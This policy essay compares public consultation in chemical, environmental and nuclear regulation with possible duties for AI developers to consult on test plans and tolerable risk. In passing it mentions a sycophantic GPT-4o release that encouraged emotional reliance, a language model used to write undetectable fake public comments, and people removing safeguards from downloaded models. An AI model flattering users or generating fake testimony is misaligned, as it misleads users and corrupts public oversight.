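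So a court made the most important correction to EPA's scope. EPA had taken public comments before it adopted the 2017 procedure, but they had not prevented the exclusion. If the objectors had had no right to sue, EPA could have kept the exclusion despite their objections.

#### Three versions of the same procedure

The groups also accused EPA of giving itself the power to leave out other uses. The Ninth Circuit rejected this, finding that the 2017 procedure did not claim any such power. The Biden administration then explicitly ruled it out in EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). Under the amended text in the eCFR, an evaluation must cover all of a chemical's uses and all the relevant ways it reaches people, including those that other laws already regulate.

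In September 2025, the Trump administration proposed to reverse much of this. The proposal would let EPA leave out particular uses, and exposures that it considered unlikely to create an unreasonable risk. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* notes that this would be the third version of the procedure since 2016.

Much of the argument is about the Act's instruction that EPA publish the hazards, exposures and uses that it "expects to consider". According to *EPA's Proposed Course Corrections to TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures*, by the law firm Wiley, EPA now thinks that these words give it some choice about what to consider. It wants that flexibility for things like impurities and uses that expose hardly anyone. EPA's position has some merit, because an agency that has to study every trace of a chemical will have less time for the uses that hurt people. In mid-July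 2026 the 2024 version of the procedures was still in force.

An AI law should avoid this by stating whether a developer may leave a listed risk out of its plan. Under the 2024 procedure, EPA can't exclude a use but can study a minor one in less depth, which is a decent compromise. A developer could similarly run a quick check on a risk it thinks is small, and say that this is all it did.

#### What took so long

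EPA often misses its deadlines for evaluating chemicals. GAO found that it finished scoping the first ten chemicals on time but missed all but one of the later deadlines for them. A court settlement requires EPA to complete 11 evaluations in 2026, and Beveridge & Diamond report that it had completed one by the end of June.

EPA's consultation on scope also ran late. The agency didn't publish drafts of those first ten scopes for comment. It took comments a year later on revised versions, in which it had dropped many exposures through air, water and waste because other laws covered them.

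The next 20 chemicals are a better test of how much consultation delays evaluations, since EPA consulted on draft scopes for those. It started the evaluations in December 2019, so the final scopes were due in June 2020. Several came out in August, about two months late. But for seven of those chemicals, EPA hadn't published a full draft evaluation by late June 2026, almost six years after settling the scope, and consultation can account for very little of that delay.

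EPA rated five more chemicals as high priority in December 2024 and should have published draft scopes by March 2025. Fifteen months after that deadline, four of the five still had no draft for anyone to comment on, so public comment can't explain this latest delay. EPA told GAO its main problem was a lack of resources, especially staff. GAO thought poor workforce planning had also contributed.

Courts can also send EPA back to an earlier step. In December 2016, EPA began evaluating methylene chloride, a solvent found in paint strippers. The 2020 evaluation covered 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). EPA restricted the chemical in 2024. On 15 September 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled both the restrictions and the finding of unreasonable risk, and told EPA to reconsider them.

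The judges thought EPA's analysis was arbitrary and lacked substantial evidence. According to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), the ruling means in practice that EPA can't play down information in its official record without a robust justification. Comments are part of that record, so a company or campaign group that sends in a study at the start can use it in court years later. This gives EPA a strong reason to deal with the study properly. The drawback is that EPA has to redo part of its work on a well-known solvent nearly ten years after starting it.

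### Animal tests in the EU

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires companies to register the chemicals they make or import and to supply safety data. For chemicals sold in large amounts, starting at 100 tonnes a year, the data can include long and expensive studies on animals. A company can't just go ahead with one of these. It has to propose the study to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and the procedure goes like this:

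1. If the study uses vertebrates, ECHA publishes the name of the chemical, the type of harm the study would look for, and a closing date.
2. Anyone has 45 days to send in "scientifically valid information and studies" on that chemical and that harm.
3. ECHA takes these into account and drafts a decision. It can approve the study, change it, reject it, or require additional ones. It normally has 180 days from receiving the proposal, although the law gave it longer for chemicals that were already on the market when REACH began.
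4. The company has 30 days to comment on the draft.
5. National authorities have 30 days to suggest amendments. If there are none, ECHA adopts the decision. If there are some, a committee of member states has 60 days to agree unanimously, and if it can't, the European Commission decides.

The company can appeal ECHA's decision. People who sent in information never get a vote, but ECHA explains in the decision how it assessed their information.

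A 2014 paper in *ALTEX* by Katy Taylor and colleagues provides some of the best evidence on how this works. From August 2009 to July 2012, ECHA published 817 proposals for animal tests on 480 chemicals, and a single coalition of animal protection groups commented on nearly half of them. The consultation was open to everyone but relied heavily on one group that cared a great deal about the result. Taylor worked with the coalition, so the paper is a participant's account.

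The coalition was most successful when it found existing data or showed that a test was legally or scientifically unjustified. It was less successful when it argued that ECHA should accept an alternative method, such as predicting a chemical's effects from those of similar ones. Taylor and colleagues thought ECHA was too conservative about accepting these methods. ECHA might reply that it has to protect people from chemicals as well as limit animal testing.

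The total effect of the comments is hard to measure, because a company can withdraw its proposal during the consultation for reasons unrelated to them. One clear change came in 2015, when, after a complaint to the European Ombudsman, ECHA began requiring companies to explain which alternatives to animal testing they had considered and publishing the explanations with the proposals.

Under REACH, regulators ask the public a much narrower question than EPA does. They ask whether anyone already has the information that the company wants to get from animal tests, and don't invite opinions about whether the chemical is dangerous or the company is trustworthy. This keeps the comments useful and quick to process, but it also means they mostly serve to prevent tests. In AI, outsiders would more often ask for additional tests, and developers would welcome their comments less.

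### Environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978, the White House Council on Environmental Quality issued regulations on scoping, the process of deciding what a study should cover. Each agency had to announce that it planned a study and invite other authorities, Native American tribes, the applicant and interested members of the public, including opponents of the project, to help decide what to include. The agency would then pick out the important issues and drop the rest.

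After that, the agency published a draft study, took comments for at least 45 days, and answered them in the final version. The regulations set no minimum time for comments on the scope, but agencies commonly allowed about 30 days.

#### A coal terminal with two scopes

A proposed coal terminal at Cherry Point, in Washington State, shows what early comments can and can't do. The terminal would have exported up to 48 million tonnes of coal a year, mostly to Asia. The US Army Corps of Engineers, the state's Department of Ecology and the local county ran a joint scoping process, which drew about 125,000 comments over roughly four months. Many commenters worried about the climate and about coal trains passing through towns far from the terminal.

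In July 2013, the state and the county announced they would study rail traffic across Washington, the effects on people's health, and the greenhouse gases from burning the coal overseas. The Army Corps had received the same comments but chose a much narrower study. The comments probably helped the state justify a broad study, but the Corps didn't have to follow them.

In 2016, the Corps refused a permit because the terminal would have interfered with the Lummi Nation's treaty right to fish there. The authorities had not finished the broader study, so nobody found out whether it would have made a difference.

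#### Time, length and the recent cuts

Environmental studies are slow. The Council on Environmental Quality calculated that studies completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years from the first announcement to the decision. A 30-day comment period on the scope is less than 2% of that time, and even Cherry Point's four months would be about 7%.

A larger drawback of scoping may be indirect, in that it gives agencies a reason to include everything. Scoping is supposed to shorten a study by removing unimportant issues, but the final studies averaged more than 600 pages. Somebody might sue an agency for leaving out something a commenter mentioned, but is unlikely to sue because a study is too long. An AI developer that had to answer comments might likewise run many shallow tests instead of a few good ones.

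Congress responded in 2023 by limiting studies to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for extraordinarily complex projects. But it also wrote early consultation into the Act by requiring agencies to ask for comments on the likely effects, the alternatives and any relevant research when they announce a study.

In 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality rescinded all of its regulations under the Act, including those on scoping. Several departments, including Energy and the Interior, then adopted procedures that no longer require them to publish a draft study for comment. They must still ask for comments at the start, a requirement only Congress can remove. The Interior Department also introduced emergency procedures for some energy and mining projects, under which it aims to finish a full study in about 28 days, with roughly ten days for comments.

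If a government consults only once, the beginning is a good time, since changing a plan is easier than repeating a study. But without a draft to review, commenters can't tell whether the agency did what they suggested until it has finished. It would be better to keep both rounds of consultation and make them short.

The Supreme Court has given agencies more control over the scope of environmental studies. In May 2025, in a case about an 88-mile railway for carrying crude oil in Utah, it held that the agency didn't have to study the effects of extra oil drilling and refining elsewhere. The justices told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on questions like this. People can still comment on the scope of a study, but they are now less likely to get a judge to change it.

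In the EU, the developer of a large project can ask the authority for an opinion on what its environmental report should cover. The authority consults other public bodies with environmental responsibilities, and the developer must base its report on that opinion. EU law doesn't require anyone to consult the public at this stage. Asking for an opinion appeals to companies because the authority can't easily complain later that they studied the wrong things.

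### How far the comparison with AI goes

Methylene chloride is the same substance it was in 2016, so a good comment on how to test it stays useful for years. AI models change often. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it, when a 45-day consultation would barely have started. Consulting separately on every update is not feasible.

But a developer could consult on a standing test plan for a category of models instead of on each model, and reuse the plan until something important changes. EPA can likewise evaluate a whole category of chemicals at once. The number of cases would also be manageable, since only a dozen or so AI companies have frameworks, while EPA has tens of thousands of chemicals to consider.

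The tests are also very different. Chemical companies mostly follow guidelines from the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. A laboratory in Japan and one in Germany will do a 90-day feeding study on rats in much the same way, and each country will accept the other's results. Because the methods are shared, anyone in the field who knows the chemical and the type of harm has a good idea of what the company will do, which is why ECHA can publish so little.

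AI developers have few standards like this, so outsiders would need to see much more of the plan. Experts will probably argue about methods, and critics could reasonably say this makes it too early to consult. The consultation therefore needs a firm closing date, after which the developer decides and gives its reasons. But outsiders also have more to contribute while the methods are unsettled. For example, the answer format that OpenAI used for its virology test hid an improvement that SecureBio, the test's designer, found later. If OpenAI had published its planned format and asked for better ones, SecureBio might have suggested one before the release.

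An AI model might learn from anything its testers put online, so developers would have to keep the actual test questions out of the consultation. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) doesn't face this problem when it consults on animal tests, because publishing a protocol doesn't affect how the animals respond.

The argument about legacy uses applies to AI models too. A developer can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, just as asbestos stays in buildings after a company stops selling it. A test plan that covered only the products a developer currently sells would repeat EPA's mistake. The phrase "reasonably foreseen" is also worth borrowing, because it would cover people who remove a downloaded model's safeguards even if the licence forbids it.

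The biggest difference between these procedures and a consultation duty for AI developers is that here a public body, not the company, has the final say. EPA sets the scope of its own evaluations, subject to the courts. ECHA, the member states or the Commission can order a chemical company to do a test it never proposed. A proposed coal terminal is reviewed by an agency rather than by the company that wants to build it. An AI developer that only had to consult would read the comments and then decide for itself what to test its own product for. A legislator could fix this by letting the regulator require an additional test, as ECHA can, but only when the developer has rejected a serious comment without a good reason.

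## Asking the public how much risk is acceptable

Regulators of chemicals and construction projects ask people what to study, but seldom ask them afterwards how much risk they would accept. AI developers rarely ask either. Of the 12 frameworks that SaferAI scored, 11 got zero for seeking outside views on how much risk to accept. Nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain did ask in the 1980s, and both arrived at numbers that engineers could use.

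### The American safety goals

American law requires nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection", but Congress never defined the phrase. For years regulators approved reactors they judged safe without calculating how much risk was left. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state its objectives clearly.

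Experts on the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote the first draft of the agency's safety goals, a trial set proposed in October 1980, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The draft set two levels for each risk, one the regulator should aim for and a higher one it should never accept. It also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a coefficient of 1.2, the figure in the earlier example of the two risks.

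The NRC then held two workshops in 1981, in Palo Alto and Harpers Ferry, with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. Those at Palo Alto attended under consulting contracts, according to the NRC, so campaigners presumably didn't have to give their time for free. The agency published a proposal for comment in February 1982, revised it in 1983, and tried it out for two years, during which its staff could not use the goals to license plants. The final version of August 1986 has two numerical goals:

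- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

At the time, about 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the first goal works out as:

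0.001 × (5 ÷ 10,000) = 5 in 10 million a year

About 2 in 1,000 died of cancer each year, which makes the second goal 2 in a million.

The 1982 proposal already contained the 0.1% figure, and the Commission kept it after four years of comments and trials. But after hearing from its advisers, the industry and the public, it changed other parts of the policy. It stopped asking for society's risk to be "as low as reasonably achievable", and decided that a plant meeting all the numerical objectives needn't be checked for further improvements worth their cost. Both changes reduced the demands on the industry. The Commission also said that nuclear power should not add significantly to society's other risks.

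One of the most important later changes came from the NRC's own staff. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant. That area is 25 times as large as the area within 10 miles, so the average would have included many people who were hardly at risk. A steering group of senior staff recommended 10 miles, and the advisory committee agreed. This made the goal considerably stricter, but few members of the public would have thought to ask for this change.

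In 1990, the Commission told its staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC, 1998). The policy statement itself had not included this guidance. The agency therefore settled exactly how to use the policy after the public had helped to discuss it.

### Tolerable risk in Britain

Britain got its figures for tolerable risk as a result of a public inquiry into whether to build a new reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. The inquiry ran from January 1983 to March 1985. Sir Frank Layfield, the planning lawyer in charge, wrote a 3,000-page report that backed the reactor, according to The Scientist's *Panel Backs New British Reactor*. He also recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on the risks that workers and the public should have to tolerate. He thought public opinion should be the basis for evaluating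 risk, but that people had too little information to form an opinion.

The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). HSE admitted that many experts thought risk figures too difficult for most people, and that some thought a public discussion would only provoke objections. It published the figures anyway, in plain English, with comparisons such as the chance of dying in a traffic accident. Comments were due by 6 May 1988, three months after publication, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, published all the comments within a year.

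In 1992, HSE revised the document. Its main figures are for one person's chance of being killed in a year:

- 1 in 1,000 is the most that workers in any industry should ordinarily have to tolerate.
- 1 in 10,000 is the most that any member of the public should have to tolerate from a large industrial plant.
- 1 in 100,000 is the benchmark for a member of the public near a new nuclear power station.
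- 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, so a company need not spend money on reducing the risk further as long as it keeps up its precautions.

Between the upper limits and 1 in a million, a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE deliberately called these risks "tolerable" rather than "acceptable". People who tolerate a risk put up with it for the sake of a benefit and expect someone to keep trying to reduce it.

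HSE based the limit for workers on what people already accepted. Few large groups of British workers faced more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed in a year. This is a sensible place to start, but it doesn't show that those workers were content, since a miner may accept a dangerous job because there isn't another one nearby. HSE then decided that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, and noted that this happened to match the average risk of dying on the roads. It gave no calculation for the factor of ten, which was a judgement about fairness.

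#### What the public changed

Public inquiries had the clearest effects. Layfield's inquiry led to the document, and a later one, into a reactor proposed for Hinkley Point, changed a number in it. Michael Barnes, the barrister who ran the later inquiry, suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 for people living nearby. HSE adopted this as its benchmark for new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general. Barnes also wanted an average of no more than 1 in 5,000 for workers at a plant. HSE refused to make that a standard because a company could improve its average by counting office staff. HSE published its reasons for both decisions.

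HSE also says it took account of the written comments, but its 1992 text doesn't link any number to them. Engineers still estimated how often reactors fail. The outside advisers HSE thanked were scientists, safety specialists and a company chairman. HSE left Parliament and the public to decide whether nuclear power's benefits are worth its risks.

The UK government has recently reopened the matter. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* argued that ministers, not individual regulators, must define how much risk is tolerable. In March 2026, the government told Parliament that an independent expert panel would review how regulators and industry interpret HSE's framework and report by June (Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*). The nuclear regulator has consulted the public on its more technical safety principles, for eight weeks ending on 18 September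 (39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*). So the public could comment on the engineering guidance, while experts reviewed the question that Layfield thought the public should help answer.

### When everyone lives next to the plant

An AI regulator could not simply copy these limits. Only a few thousand people may live within a mile of a reactor, but a pandemic that someone started with a model's help could reach anybody. Suppose a regulator applied the American limit on accidental deaths to AI and treated all 340 million Americans as neighbours:

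340,000,000 × (5 ÷ 10,000,000) = 170 deaths a year, on average

A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 1.7 million people would just meet that limit. Many people would find this outrageous, even though the risk to each of them is tiny. AI therefore needs a limit on the risk of large disasters as well as on the risk to any one person.

HSE faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It looked at other disasters that Britain guarded against, such as a flood overtopping the Thames Barrier, whose designers had to keep the chance of that below 1 in 1,000 a year. In 1988 it concluded that a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable if the chance of a considerable accident was 1 in 10,000 a year. In 1992 it switched to a limit for each plant, partly because the government would approve plants one at a time, though it warned that their combined risk still mattered.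 If 20 AI models each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of a disaster from any of them would be about 1 in 500.

Reactor engineers could estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, though even they allowed for up to a tenfold error because some human factors were hard to measure. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted attack that well. This weakens the case for making developers prove that they meet a numerical limit, but a number can still be useful. The NRC wanted its figures to aid professional judgement, not replace it. For example, if the public would tolerate a 1 in 100,000 chance of some disaster, and experts put the chance of a model causing it at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the model is too dangerous even by the lowest estimate.

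### What happened when people were asked about AI

The best-known public consultation exercises on AI have mostly asked people which risks worry them or how a chatbot should behave. They have not asked how likely a disaster would have to be before a developer should hold back a model.

The public exercise most relevant to choosing which risks to test for is *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), in which the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project set out to learn what risks Americans wanted developers to measure. In June 2023, it recruited 1,000 people who matched the population by age, sex, income and region. Each person saw pairs of statements about making AI safe and picked the more important one in each pair. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants added the other 44, including the five that ranked highest. Six people then discussed the results with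 OpenAI.

The highest-ranked statement was about people relying too much on something they don't understand. One participant compared AI with satellite navigation, which they said had stopped people learning their way around, and added, "I see myself falling into that same trap." On average, statements about oversight, understanding and governance ranked above those about any type of harm. Misuse ranked highest among the harms.

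The method has some weaknesses. The top statement combines two ideas, understanding AI and depending on it, so a vote for it could be a vote for either. A ranking also can't show how much risk people accept, because they might find the risk in 50th place intolerable too. The organisers removed statements that nobody could act on, such as one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". That makes sense for choosing tests, but in a consultation on acceptable risk it would exclude people who think the acceptable level is zero.

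The Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies create evaluations for overreliance. OpenAI agreed that the issue needed more thorough evaluation but did not name a new test. About 18 months later, it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and it said only afterward that it would test all future models for encouraging emotional reliance. The thousand ordinary people who took part in the exercise had identified roughly the right problem well before OpenAI had a release test for it, although the concern they described was slightly different. The exercise may not have influenced OpenAI's decision, since the company's own researchers had also been studying the subject.

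Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, published in October 2023 with the same non-profit, went further by using the public's views to train a model. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot's behaviour and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic turned the most widely supported rules into a "constitution", a set of written principles for training. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The company trained one small model on each version and compared them using tests that it, not the public, had chosen. The models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social characteristics. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from this project to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

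In OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, more than 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible replies to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes to it and rejected or postponed others. OpenAI also released the data, which researchers could use to build tests of model behaviour. It did not ask participants which dangers should be grounds for stopping a release.

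These were all closer to surveys than to deliberation, in which people hear evidence and argue about it before deciding. Belgium tried deliberation in 2024, when 60 randomly selected people spent three weekends discussing AI policy. In 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a forum on how AI agents should behave, with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. Neither set a tolerable level of risk for frontier models.

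There is no public evidence that any of these exercises led a developer to add a test that could delay a release. Ziosi and colleagues list this as an open problem. Several standards tell organisations to involve the people their systems affect, but offer few methods for turning what those people say into decisions about risk. Part of the explanation is probably that the companies asked about behaviour because they were willing to change it.

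### Who writes in

Open consultations have a different problem, because most people don't take part in them. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them. More than half of the comments came from business. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. This doesn't prove that the agencies were biased, since companies may have sent better evidence, but a consultation like this would be a poor way to find out how much risk the public will accept.

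Later research suggests that the imbalance begins before the comment period. *Rulemaking in the Shade*, by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters (2011), examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before EPA proposed a rule, industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Industry also sent about four-fifths of the comments, and public interest groups commented on only about half of the rules. The rules were highly technical, as rules on AI testing would be.

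Campaigners can be unrepresentative too. In 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate on genetically modified crops, with hundreds of local meetings and about 37,000 completed questionnaires. The organisers suspected that mostly committed people would turn up, so they also ran discussion groups for 77 people who had not sought out the debate. These people started out much less certain than those who came to the meetings. As they learned more, they became more worried about the crops, but also more willing to accept some possible benefits. So the public was less hostile than the people at the meetings, but its hostility didn't come only from ignorance.

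#### Comments from nobody

Some comments submitted to public consultations are fake. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that about 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced more than 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, mostly through marketing firms that used people's names without their consent. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old college student who opposed repeal used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names.

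Those comments were crude, and many repeated the same wording. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model, GPT-2, to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. When Weiss asked people to tell his comments from real ones, the people did no better than chance. He then told the government which comments to ignore. Today's models could do this far more convincingly.

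A regulator can handle duplicate and fake comments if it treats comments as arguments and not as votes. A statistical objection, such as that 20 novices per group are too few, is right or wrong whoever makes it, and a million copies don't strengthen it. Fake comments do more damage when someone invents experience, for instance by posing as a nurse who has seen patients harmed, so a regulator should check the identity of anyone whose personal testimony it relies on. But the number of comments for or against a level of risk is worthless as a measure of public opinion.

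### Fear and the news

Others besides HSE's experts have doubted that ordinary people can judge risk. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes surveys from the late 1970s in which members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

News coverage may partly explain why people misjudge how often different causes kill. Barbara Combs and Slovic (1979) counted reports of deaths in two American newspapers and found about three times as many articles on murders as on all diseases, although diseases killed about 100 times as many people. Readers' estimates of how often people died from each cause were skewed in similar ways. Combs and Slovic noted that the newspapers might have been reflecting people's interests rather than shaping them.

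However, ignorance explains only part of the gap between experts and the public. When Slovic and his colleagues asked how many people nuclear power killed in an average year, members of the public gave low figures. They still ranked it as the greatest risk because they thought a bad year could be catastrophic, and because they dreaded radiation and had no control over it. The experts' rankings followed expected deaths much more closely. The two groups therefore disagreed partly about how much extra weight a disaster deserves, which is a question of values.

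The Collective Intelligence Project's results also don't seem to simply reflect news coverage. Participants voted within weeks of a widely reported statement in which the heads of leading AI companies compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yet statements about AI taking over ranked below those about misuse and inaccurate answers. This is only weak evidence, because misuse was in the news too.

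#### What briefing does

In 2017, South Korea's government had a panel of citizens advise on whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed about 20,000 people and chose 500 who matched the population, including in their views on the reactors. Participants studied material from both sides for about a month, then spent three days questioning experts and talking in small groups. Of the 471 who completed the process, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors, up from 36.6% at the start, when about as many were undecided.

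53% of the panel also recommended that the country reduce its use of nuclear power in future, so the nuclear industry had not simply won them over. The government followed both recommendations. Briefed people can evidently separate a decision about one project from a view about a whole technology, and a panel on AI would need to do the same. The result doesn't show that the panel was right, and a panel given one-sided briefings could have reached different conclusions. Opponents and supporters should both be able to check the material before a panel sees it.

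### Asking and then ignoring

A government that asks a randomly chosen group for advice doesn't have to follow it. In 2019, the French government brought together 150 randomly chosen people to propose ways of cutting the country's greenhouse gas emissions. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to regulators or to a referendum. He rejected three of the 149 proposals straight away, and the government later weakened many others. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

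The net neutrality consultation was open to the same complaint. Ryan Singel, a Stanford researcher, set aside the form letters and found that 99.7% of the about 800,000 comments that people seemed to have written themselves opposed the repeal. The commission went ahead anyway, though many commenters probably thought they were voting. It was entitled to do so, because people who comment are not a representative sample of the country and an agency has to decide on the merits.

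An honest consultation has to state in advance what people can change. HSE did this fairly well. It kept the final decision on its own limits, published the comments, and explained why it had accepted one of Barnes's numbers and refused another. An AI regulator that consults a citizens' panel should be free to refuse its recommendations, but it should have to answer each one publicly, in writing, by a fixed date, and let the panel reply in public.

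### Whom to ask about what

The four main formats suit different questions. The last column of the table applies them to the invented trial of 40 novices.

| Format | Good for | Main weakness | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open comment | Finding mistakes, missing evidence and overlooked risks | Organised groups dominate, and some comments are fake | Are 20 novices per group enough? |
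| Expert panel | Estimating how likely and how severe a harm is | Members can present their values as facts | How much would a success ratio of 1.6 raise the chance of an attack? |
| Stakeholder board | Negotiating rules that affected groups will have to live with | People without an organisation have no seat | Who should pay for larger trials, and who should see the results? |
| Citizens' panel | Weighing risks against benefits | It is slow, and depends on fair briefing | How much extra chance of an attack is the model worth? |

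The members of Britain's Health and Safety Commission represented employers, workers, local authorities and the public. The Commission could approve general policy, including the limits on tolerable risk, but the law stopped it from telling the Health and Safety Executive how to decide a particular licence. A similar board for AI would need the same restriction, because companies with a seat on it would otherwise vote on their rivals' models.

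Choosing board members would be harder for AI than for factories. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard whose list of people affected by self-driving cars includes pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. A general-purpose model affects nearly everyone, so any board small enough to be practical will leave most of them out. A randomly selected panel avoids this problem because its members don't have to represent an interest.

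A regulator, not a developer, should convene the citizens' panel, because whoever writes the question can rule out awkward answers. The regulator could borrow HSE's structure and ask the panel to set two levels of risk: one above which no benefit would justify releasing a model, and one below which developers need not reduce the risk further. Experts would first brief the panel on their risk estimates and on what different weightings of disasters would imply. The panel would also need to hear what people would lose if a useful model came out late or never.

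The panel would set a tolerance for each type of harm, such as a biological attack, rather than for each new model. Experts would then have to decide which test results should worry a developer, given that tolerance, and for now this would involve a lot of guesswork. The regulator could follow the NRC and compare the tolerances with its existing decisions for two years before making the tolerances binding. The NRC found that its past decisions were generally consistent with its safety goals, though this depended on how staff applied the goals and treated the uncertainties. An AI regulator might well find larger differences, and it could bring those cases back to the panel.

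## Writing a duty that fits the pace of releases and survives in court

A citizens' panel can take months, but a consultation on test plans has to be faster to keep up with releases. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). In the United States, courts treat a duty to publish as a restriction on free speech, so the duty also has to survive legal challenges.

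The most workable design is a yearly consultation on a standing test plan, with a fast supplement when something unexpected happens. The law should mostly require developers to publish facts about their own tests, because American judges are wary of laws that make companies publish opinions.

### Three designs on one calendar

Suppose Google had to consult separately on every model and take comments for 45 days, EPA's minimum for the draft scope of a chemical evaluation. If it then needed two weeks to answer the comments and three weeks to run the tests, it would have to publish each plan 80 days before the release. The fourth model came out on 18 November, so its plan would have been due on 30 August, about a month before the first of the four came out. The number of consultations open at any time would be:

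45 ÷ 16 ≈ 2.8

If five companies released models this quickly, a statistician who wanted to follow them all would have 14 consultations open at once. Cutting the comment period to two weeks would leave about one open per company, but it would still delay every release. Few academics could write a useful reply that fast, 23 times a year.

A developer could instead consult once a year on a standing plan. It might take comments from 1 January to 14 February and put the plan into effect on 1 March. The consultation would not delay any release, and commenters would have one document to read. But if a danger appeared at a random time, the next consultation would be six months away on average, and Google would release about 11 models in the meantime.

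A fast way to supplement the testing plan would fix most of this. After an unexpected result or incident, the developer would have a week to publish a change to its plan, two weeks to take comments and a week to answer them. It could run the new test straight away, since the comments would be used only to improve it.

Parts of such a duty already exist. California makes large developers review their frameworks at least once a year and publish material changes, as the National Law Review notes, but it gives nobody a chance to comment. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, goes further for the largest developers. If an outside assessor decides that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, the assessor has seven days to submit a supplementary report. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the assessor has seven more to evaluate the response.

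### What each design would have done about Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says has unprecedented cyber capabilities. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a model of the same class, which led Anthropic to withdraw its best models. Bullock says the government was apparently caught by surprise, and that people disagree about how serious the vulnerability behind the order was.

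If Anthropic had been consulting on each model, its plan for Fable 5 would have been due by 24 March, before the public had heard of Mythos. People could have commented until 8 May, so some might have used the news from April. Once Fable 5 was out, though, they would have had to wait for the next model's consultation to raise anything new.

A yearly consultation would have closed in February. The plan would surely have included cyberattacks, but most commenters would have had much weaker models in mind, and they could not have commented again until January 2027.

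With a fast supplement, Anthropic would have had to revise its cyber tests when it discovered what Mythos could do. Even if the 28-day process had started on 30 April, it would have ended on 28 May, two weeks before the order. Outsiders could have asked how hard Anthropic had tried to get around the safeguards on its public models. They might still have missed the vulnerability that worried the government, and a second supplement about it would have come too late, because it would have taken 28 days and the models were back after 19.

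| Design | Delay to each release | Consultations open at Google's pace | Effect on the Mythos case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult on each model | Up to 80 days, unless the developer plans far ahead | About 3 | Comments open before the April news, and stop before 12 June |
| Consult once a year | None | 1, for six weeks a year | Comments close two months or so before the news |
| Consult once a year, with fast supplements | None | 1, plus any supplements | New tests and answers by 28 May |

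The supplement is the best of the three, but it depends on the developer admitting that something has changed. It should also apply to competitors, because if one company finds that its model has a dangerous new ability, other companies' models will probably have it soon. The regulator should be able to make them all update their plans.

### Drafting choices and how they fail

#### Coverage and triggers

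California's computing threshold already misses most of the Claude models released in 2026. The July text of the FRONTIER bill directs the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms when reviewing the bill's own threshold. Those improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only allows the Under Secretary to raise it.

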